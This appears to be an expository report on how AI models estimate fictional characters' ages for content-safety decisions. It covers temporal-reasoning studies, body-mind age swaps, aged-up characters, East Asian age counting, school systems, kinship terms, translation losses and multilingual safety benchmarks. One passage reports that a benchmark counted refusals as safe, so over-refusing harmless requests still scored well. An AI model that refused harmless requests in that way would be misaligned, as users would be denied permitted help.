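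Underwood (2023), in *Using GPT-4 to measure the passage of time in fiction*, asked GPT-4 how much time passed in 121 short passages. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with human readers' estimates, compared with 0.74 between two readers and 0.35 to 0.49 for programs that counted words. In a passage from *Jane Eyre*, the narrator recalls something she heard when she was six and then describes a week of dreams. GPT-4 counted the week but not the childhood memory. A model needs to make the same distinction to judge a character's age in a scene. But the passages covered anything from minutes to years, so a model's estimates could have a high correlation with readers' estimates without the model being able to distinguish a jump of two years from one of three.

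*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee et al., 2024) found a more serious weakness when models had to play a character at a fixed point in a story. It used 14 characters from four series of novels, including Harry Potter. A model playing Harry in his first year at school, for example, shouldn't know whom he will marry if someone asks about his wife. The prompts told the models not to mention later events, but with ordinary prompting methods none of the four models answered more than 51% of such questions correctly.

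The models did much better when a separate step first worked out when the event in the question took place and added a warning to the prompt if it lay in the character's future. Scores for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o rose to between 92.5% and 95.5%. Both models are old, and the test measured what characters know rather than how old they seem. Still, the result is a reason to try working out a character's age in the scene separately and adding it to the prompt before the model writes.

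Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArcANE*, extended this work from knowledge to behaviour. They divided characters' development into phases, labelled each phase with a life stage from child to older adult, and tested each character with the same situation in every phase. For example, when a former bully asks Harry for help, Harry should refuse early in the series but agree near the end. Six models played 25 characters from five books. All six did best when given a summary of how the character had changed up to that point, which beat the best alternative by 2.2 to 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The same automated process produced these summaries and the reference answers used for scoring, which may have favoured the summaries. The result suggests that a roleplay covering many years needs more than one fixed character card, but the scores don't measure how often a model wrote a child as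 an adult.

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models estimate the time that passes in 40 novels. GPT-4.1 scored 0.58 on the shortest novels but 0.38 on the longest, barely above the 0.35 expected from random pairs of estimates. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout did no worse on the longest novels than on the shortest.

Neither result is strong evidence about accuracy, because the researchers had no correct answers from human readers. They compared a model's estimate for the whole book with the sum of its estimates for single chapters. If three years pass between two chapters, the sum may leave them out. The models' scores for time were also about as good when they received only the title and author, so the scores may not reflect how well they followed the story.

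Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on flashbacks in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote 360 passages that place events relative to one another, with few dates. Five models received each passage with a list of its events and had to state how every pair was related in time. When the passage and the list both put the later event first, as in a flashback, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right about 74% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for other before-and-after pairs. GPT-6 Luna scored 71% on the flashback pairs. In about three quarters of their errors on pairs told in reverse, these two models and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered that the event told first had happened first.

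A model that made this mistake with Runa could place the accident after the crossing and write her as 25 when she is 15. The percentages cover only the pairs that the models answered in a usable format, and there is no human score to compare them with. The test cost about nine dollars, so it used inexpensive models, and the leading ones may do better. In *NEST* (2026), a test on long videos, flashbacks were also unusually hard. Five of its seven models scored zero on them, though video results are weak evidence about text.

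### When body and mind differ in age

In fantasy and science fiction, a character's age can change without time passing. In some of these stories, body and mind change together. If a spell turns a king of 50 into a boy of eight who remembers nothing of his reign, he is a child until the spell wears off. If a treatment gives a woman of 70 the body she had at 40, she is an adult before and after.

In other stories, only the character's body or only their mind changes age. A model could then judge the character's age by the body or by the mind, or it could treat the character as a minor if either is a child's.

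| Character | By the body | By the mind | Minor if either is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A captain of 40 in the body of an eight-year-old, with her memories intact | Minor | Adult | Minor |
| A boy of 12 who wakes up in a grown man's body | Adult | Minor | Minor |
| A man of 35 who has forgotten the last twenty years | Adult | Usually adult | Usually adult |
| A girl of 15 who wakes after sixty years frozen | Minor | Minor | Minor |

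Judging age by the body is practical because stories usually describe it. But this rule would wrongly count the boy of 12 as an adult, although he still thinks, speaks and worries like a child. Judging by the mind would correctly count him as a child and take account of the captain's experience. But it would also count Claudia, the child vampire, as an adult, and so allow a sexual scene that described an eight-year-old's body.

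The third rule is the best for content that the developers forbid, because each of the other two allows scenes that portray a child. Its drawback is that the captain can't have a love scene with her husband while the spell lasts, though she can still command her ship, argue with him about money and hunt for the cure. Once she has her own body back, she is an adult in every later scene, but a flashback to her weeks as a child still portrays her in a child's body.

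In *Freaky Friday*, a mother and her teenage daughter wake up in each other's bodies. Under the third rule, both count as minors until they change back, the mother because she is in a teenager's body and the daughter because she still has a teenager's mind. This hardly restricts the story, which is about school, family and work.

The third rule is meant for stories in which a child has moved into another body or a spell has turned a character back into a child. It doesn't treat adults with learning disabilities as minors, because they have adult minds.

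A man of 35 with amnesia who has forgotten everything since he was 15 is still an adult. He may not recognise his wife, but he can read her letters and start to understand the life he has lost. If the story instead portrays him as a schoolboy who waits for his mother to collect him and dreads Monday's maths lesson, the model should treat him as a minor until the portrayal changes.

None of the developers' rules described so far covers these cases. AO3 has an entry on robots, elves, aliens and a 300-year-old vampire who was turned at 12, but it mostly leaves them to the creator's judgement. AO3 can do this because it allows the works either way, and the rule only determines which ones need a warning label. A model has to decide whether to write the scene at all.

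### Grown-up versions of child characters

Fan fiction writers often imagine a child character as an adult, which they call "ageing up". Published authors do it too. At the end of J. M. Barrie's *Peter and Wendy*, Wendy and her brothers have grown up, and Peter comes back for her to find that she is married with a daughter and has forgotten how to fly.

Barrie's readers can tell that the grown-up Wendy is an adult without knowing her exact age. If a character card says "Wendy, 25" but she still sleeps in the nursery, her brothers are still small, and her father still sends her to bed, only the number has changed. For Wendy to be an adult, she and everyone around her must have lived through the years in between. She also needs an adult's body and responsibilities, and the narration has to present her as a woman throughout. Mentioning her job isn't enough if the rest of the scene describes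 her as a girl again.

When a user names a well-known child character and gives no age, the character's age in the original work is the best estimate. The committee that enforces AO3's rules instead assumes a character is 18 or older if nothing in the work indicates otherwise, even if the character is a minor in the original (*Spotlight on Policy & Abuse*, 2025). If that assumption is wrong, a work on AO3 lacks a label, but a model that made the same mistake could write something its developer bans outright.

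AO3's way of weighing the evidence is more useful. The committee considers stated ages together with contextual clues, such as whether the work is clearly set when the character was a minor. One of the post's sample reports cites a line in chapter 2 about a seventeenth birthday three weeks earlier as evidence of the character's age in chapter 4. A model should likewise carry an age forward until the story shows that enough time has passed for the character to be older.

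If the user adds "Five years later" just after a refusal, it is weak evidence that the character is now an adult, like any other new age given at that point. If the next scene has the same classroom and the same friends, the character hasn't grown up, and the model should decline again. It can still write about the later years as part of the wider story, such as the character's first job or her brother's wedding.

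Even a carefully written adult version leaves some doubt. A model has learned about a famous child character mostly from texts about the child, so it may give the adult the child's looks and habits. Many readers will also still picture the child. A service could therefore reasonably refuse sexual content about characters known mainly as children, whatever their stated age. This would prevent some authors who had written convincing adults from including sexual scenes, but they could still write about other parts of adult life, such as Wendy's marriage, career and daughter.

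## Age cues across languages and cultures

A character born in April 1900 would be 25 in January 1926, but a Korean novelist of the time could have called her 27. Countries also differ in how they name school years, when they treat people as adults, and which family words people use to address non-relatives. A model that reads every story as if it were set in the United States will misjudge some characters' ages by a year or two and others by much more.

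### Counting ages in East Asia

Under the traditional method, which began in China and spread to Korea, Japan and Vietnam, a baby is one at birth and everyone gains a year at New Year. A Korean baby born on 31 December therefore turns two the next day. The modern Korean version starts the year on 1 January, so the calculation is simple:

**Korean age = current year − birth year + 1**

Korean age is one more than international age if the person's birthday has passed that year, and two more if it hasn't. Suppose a character named Jiwoo was born on 10 November 2008 and appears in a scene set in March 2026. Her Korean age is 2026 − 2008 + 1, or 19, but her international age is 17. If her card lists her age as 19 without saying that this is her Korean age, she looks like an adult even though she is a minor.

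| Korean age | International age | Under 18? |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16 or 17 | Yes |
| 19 | 17 or 18 | Possibly |
| 20 | 18 or 19 | No |

South Korea's National Assembly voted in December 2022 to make international age the standard for official purposes, and the change took effect on 28 June 2023. Many Koreans still use the older count, Korean age, in conversation. The word "man" before a number marks it as an international age, but writers often leave it out. The date of a text helps somewhat, since a bare number in a card from 2019 is more likely to be a Korean age than one in a card from 2026. Asking for the character's birth date is better, because it is the same under either system.

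Some South Korean rules use a third method, which subtracts the birth year from the current year. People can buy alcohol from 1 January of the year in which they turn 19, so a legal buyer may be 18 by international counting but can't be 17.

The model can also convert an age that is already international. If it subtracts two years from 19, it will mistake an adult woman for a minor. It may also be unclear which count a historical novel uses. Japan adopted international ages by law in 1902, but people kept using the old count, and the government passed another law in 1950 to discourage this. A "girl of eighteen" in a novel set in eighteenth-century Edo may be 16 or 17 by the international count, unless the modern author has already converted her age.

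### Coming of age

The meanings of terms such as "minor" and "of age" depend on local law. Japan lowered its age of majority from 20 to 18 on 1 April 2022, so a character described as a minor in a Japanese novel set in 2015 could be 19. South Korea's civil law still sets majority at 19, and Thailand's at 20. In Scotland, people can make most contracts from 16, so a character there who is "old enough to sign for herself" may be under 18. The model should first work out which ages the phrase covers in that country and year, then compare them with 18.

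Coming-of-age ceremonies also mark different ages in different countries. A *quinceañera* in Mexico celebrates a girl's fifteenth birthday, often with speeches about her becoming a woman. A debut in the Philippines usually celebrates a woman's eighteenth. Many Japanese towns still hold their ceremony for people who turn 20 that school year, even though Japan lowered the legal age of adulthood to 18 in 2022. "Her coming-of-age party" is therefore evidence that a character is a minor in a story set in Mexico, but an adult in one set in the Philippines or Japan.

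### The same school word in different countries

The American grades described earlier are only one system. This table gives the usual ages of pupils who start on time and never repeat a year.

| Term | Where | Usual age |
|---|---|---|
| College | United States | 18 to 22 |
| Sixth-form college | England | 16 to 18 |
| *Collège* | France | 11 to 15 |
| Sixth form | England | 16 to 18 |
| *Sixième* ("sixth") | France | 11 or 12 |
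| Form 5 | Malaysia | 16 or 17 |
| Year 12 | England | 16 or 17 |
| Class 12 | India | 17 or 18 |
| *Première* ("first") | France | 16 or 17 |

French secondary schools number their years downwards, so a pupil moves from *sixième* to *première* and then to the final year, *terminale*. English schools number upwards but start a year earlier than American ones, so Year 12 is equivalent to eleventh grade. An English pupil in Year 12 is almost certainly a minor, while an American twelfth-grader may be an adult.

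The word "college" is the most likely to make a model mistake a minor for an adult. In American usage, being in the first year of college is strong evidence that a character is an adult, but a character who "starts college in September" and lives in Leeds is probably 16. Spelling and other school terms can identify the country when the story doesn't name it. The user's language is a weaker clue, because someone writing in Korean may set the story in London.

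### Where many pupils are older than their grade

Even a correctly identified school year leaves a wide range of possible ages in countries where many children start late or repeat years. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, counts pupils as over-age when they are at least two years older than the intended age for their grade. In African lower secondary schools, 37% of boys and 23% of girls were over-age in 2024, compared with 11% and 8% worldwide, according to UNESCO and FAWE's *Gender equity in access to education in Africa* (2026). Girls more often finish on time partly because those who fall behind face growing pressure to leave school and marry. The same grade is therefore slightly stronger evidence that a character is a minor when the character is a girl.

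Individual countries differ widely from the average. Carew, Rotenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Counting who makes the grade*, recalculated the figures from household surveys and found that 16.1% of lower secondary pupils in Zimbabwe were over-age, 54.7% in Ghana and 82.8% in Guinea-Bissau. The published reports for these countries had given lower numbers because they counted only pupils who were too old for the last grade of their school level, which left out, for example, a 14-year-old in a class meant for 12-year-olds.

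The narrower count is more useful for judging a character's age. Ghana's last year of lower secondary school is meant for 14-year-olds, so the published figure of 34.5% is the share of all lower secondary pupils who were 16 or older. In the last year alone, the share was 55.7%. If all of those pupils moved up on time, they would be at least 17 when they started upper secondary school and at least 18 by the end of that school year. The American equivalent is tenth grade, where perhaps 2% of pupils are 18 by the end of May. The actual share of Ghanaian pupils who are 18 by the end of their first year of upper secondary school is probably well below 55.7%, because over-age pupils are more likely to drop out, but it must be far above 2%.

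Late schooling also delays graduation. Counting people who finish lower secondary school more than five years late raises the completion rate by nine percentage points in low-income countries and by four worldwide, according to UNESCO's Global Education Monitoring Report (2026).

In Liberia, an extreme case, 20% of 18-year-olds are still in primary school, according to SCOPE's *Access*, a page on a UNESCO website about progress in education. That figure is a share of 18-year-olds, not of primary pupils. Most primary pupils are much younger, so one in a story set in Monrovia is still very probably a child.

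These figures make a stated adult age easier to believe, but they don't establish one when none is stated. An 18-year-old in the first year of upper secondary school is quite ordinary in Ghana, whereas Callie's claim to be 18 in sixth grade was nearly a contradiction, so there is no reason to treat the Ghanaian pupil's card as mistaken. But many of her classmates are minors, so the model should treat her like the American twelfth-grader and decline romance. A writer in Accra may also picture a pupil of the intended age for that school year, whatever the surveys show.

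### Sibling words and diminutives

In several Asian languages, people routinely use sibling words for friends, strangers and partners.

| Word | Literal meaning | Who else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| *Oppa* (Korean) | A woman's older brother | Her older male friend or boyfriend |
| *Anh* and *em* (Vietnamese) | Older brother and younger sibling | A husband and wife |
| *Onēsan* (Japanese) | Older sister | A young woman the speaker doesn't know |
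| *Kuya* and *ate* (Filipino) | Older brother and older sister | A bus driver, a shop assistant or an older colleague |

Kinship terms used to address someone show, at most, who is older. A woman who calls a man *oppa* in Korean is normally younger than he is, which matters little if he is 45 but leaves real doubt about whether she is an adult if he is 19. Some uses don't even show who is older. A Vietnamese wife usually calls her husband *anh* even if he is a year younger, and a Japanese mother may call her own daughter "big sister" because the younger children do.

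Vietnamese speakers use kinship terms such as *em* (younger sibling) and *anh* (older brother) where English speakers say "I" and "you", so these terms appear in almost every line of dialogue. A husband calls his wife *em*, so a model that counted each *em* as a sign of youth would soon classify a 50-year-old wife as a child with high confidence. The pair of terms two speakers use for each other is more informative than either term alone. A teacher also calls a pupil *em*, but the pupil answers with *thầy* or *cô*, the words for a male or female teacher, while a wife answers with *anh*.

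Diminutives, word endings that literally mean "small", cause a similar problem in European languages. Like English pet names, Spanish *-ito* and *-ita* and Portuguese *-inho* and *-inha* mostly show how the speaker feels, and often express affection or politeness. An *abuelita* is a grandmother, and a Brazilian who offers a guest a *cafezinho* isn't necessarily offering a small coffee. The footballer Ronaldinho kept his name, "little Ronaldo", into his thirties.

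In Russian, "Sasha" is the everyday short form of Aleksandr or Aleksandra at any age, and a wife may call her husband "Sashenka" just as his mother does. A first name with a patronymic (a name formed from the father's), as in "Anna Petrovna", suggests an adult. Pupils use this form for teachers, and staff use it for senior colleagues. People seldom use it for a child except as a joke.

### What a translation into English can lose

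A service may translate a story into English before checking it, because it has a better classifier or more reviewers in English. The translation can remove an age cue or create a false one. These two lines are invented:

> "Little sister, did you lock the shop?" "Yes, older brother. The tax form is on your desk."

> Maëlle cycled to college with her friends.

The first example is a literal translation of a Vietnamese scene in which a couple in their forties close their shop for the night. In English they seem to be siblings, one of them perhaps young, so a system that checks only the translation may raise a false alarm when they celebrate their anniversary. The second example comes from a French story about a 12-year-old at a *collège*. An English reader would take her for a woman of about 20 and miss that she is a child.

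A competent translator, human or machine, avoids both mistakes. Other losses are harder to avoid because English lacks a distinction that the original makes. Russian has *devochka* for a little girl and *devushka* for a teenager or young woman, but both usually become "girl". German has *Schülerin* for a school pupil and *Studentin* for a university student, but American English calls both students. Translators may also shorten "Anna Petrovna" to "Anna" because the full form sounds heavy, which removes evidence that she is an adult.

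A smooth translation can be more misleading than a clumsy one. A literal "older brother" looks odd and may prompt a reviewer to check the Vietnamese, but if a translator replaces every *em* with "dear", the English doesn't show whether the speaker was addressing a wife or a pupil. A service can reduce these losses by sending the original with the translation and asking the translator to note any ages, school years and forms of address. A model that reads the language well can also judge the original directly, but it must still account for how people there count ages.

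### What multilingual safety tests have measured

Research on safety in different languages has concentrated on whether models refuse harmful requests. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models, each a model with particular settings. They sent 315 requests in ten languages, repeating each ten times, and collected 1.9 million responses. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, although models are usually expected to do worst in languages with little training text.

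A single failure rate doesn't show why a model failed, so the researchers used a method from exam design. It separately estimates how safely a model behaves in general, how hard each request is, how hard each language is, and how much harder a particular request becomes in a particular language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the last of these, though serious mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme cases.

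Native speakers then examined 30 extreme cases in which the translation was perfect. In 12 of them, they found that the idea was foreign to the culture or that the request had lost some of its force, for example by sounding more casual. Zhang and colleagues treat this as only a plausible cause because the sample was small. An age cue could lose its force in the same way. "She's in Form 5" is easy to translate accurately, but it suggests no particular age to a reader who doesn't know the school system.

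The study provides little evidence about false alarms. It counted refusals as safe, but in a separate check, GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, so a model that refused those would have scored well for being overcautious.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open-weight safety classifier and tests it on about 29,000 examples in 17 languages. For each approach to the problem, the paper reports false alarms and misses separately from each other and from overall accuracy. It also warns that a classifier can do well in English and much worse in other languages if it wasn't trained to tell safe from unsafe text in them. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains a classifier on only 13 of them. That classifier labels text as safe or unsafe, so its output doesn't show whether it took a character for a minor.

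Both projects made their multilingual examples by translating English ones. This is a serious limitation for judging age, because English stories translated into Korean will seldom give ages in the Korean system, and the couples in them will use names more often than *oppa*. A classifier could score equally well on the English and Korean examples and still misjudge characters' ages in stories written by Koreans.

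*Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling* (Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several open-weight models could infer singers' gender and ethnicity from more than 10,000 song lyrics. The models did well, but most leaned towards North American ethnicities, while one small DeepSeek model leaned towards Asian ones. Models might similarly assume that a story is set in North America, and so tend to read "college" in the American sense. The study did not test this, since it used lyrics rather than roleplays and did not ask about age.

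None of these four studies was designed to measure how models interpret age cues. A suitable test would use stories that native speakers wrote in their own languages, and have readers from the same country judge the characters' ages. It would then compare a model's judgement of the original with its judgement of an English translation.

### Whether the line should always be 18

Anthropic's definition of a minor doesn't depend on local law, and a story's historical period presumably doesn't matter either. One objection is that this imposes a modern standard on societies that did not share it. Shakespeare's Juliet is 13, and Marie Antoinette married the future king of France at 14. A novelist may want to show such a marriage as the people involved saw it, and a model that treats every young bride as an emergency will write poor historical fiction. A user in a country where the age of majority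 is 16 might also ask why an American company's rule should decide who counts as an adult.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives this objection some support, because it defines a child as anyone under 18 unless national law sets a lower age of majority.

The main argument for a fixed age threshold is that authors control the setting. If a story's laws decided who was a minor, an author could lower the age of majority in an invented kingdom as easily as typing "18" on a character card. The developers' rules restrict what a model writes for present-day users, so the customs of a story set in 1770 have no obvious bearing on those rules. With a fixed threshold, the same character is also treated the same way for users in Seoul, Glasgow and Lagos.

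A fixed line does limit writers, but less than the objection suggests. A model can describe Marie Antoinette's wedding, the treaty behind it, and her homesickness at Versailles without presenting the marriage as a romance. It can explain *Romeo and Juliet* to a class and discuss why Juliet's father rushes her marriage. Under Anthropic's instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 could not write new love scenes for a 13-year-old Juliet. Some serious writers will regard that as a loss, though they could still write a version about adult lovers.

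An operator may reasonably set a stricter age limit. A South Korean service could use 19 to match local law, which would also avoid most arguments about final-year pupils. It could not use 16, because the developers' policies would still apply.

The threshold for adulthood stays at 18, but the weight of a cue has to change with the setting. A job, a husband and a household are good evidence of adulthood in a story set in modern Toronto, but in fourteenth-century Florence a girl of 16 might have a husband and a household, and a boy of 12 might have a job. Schooling can also become weaker evidence of childhood, since a scholar in imperial China might still be studying for the state examinations at 40. If a Florentine merchant's wife has no stated age and the user asks for a love scene, her marriage isn't enough evidence to treat her as an adult, though a grown-up son would be.
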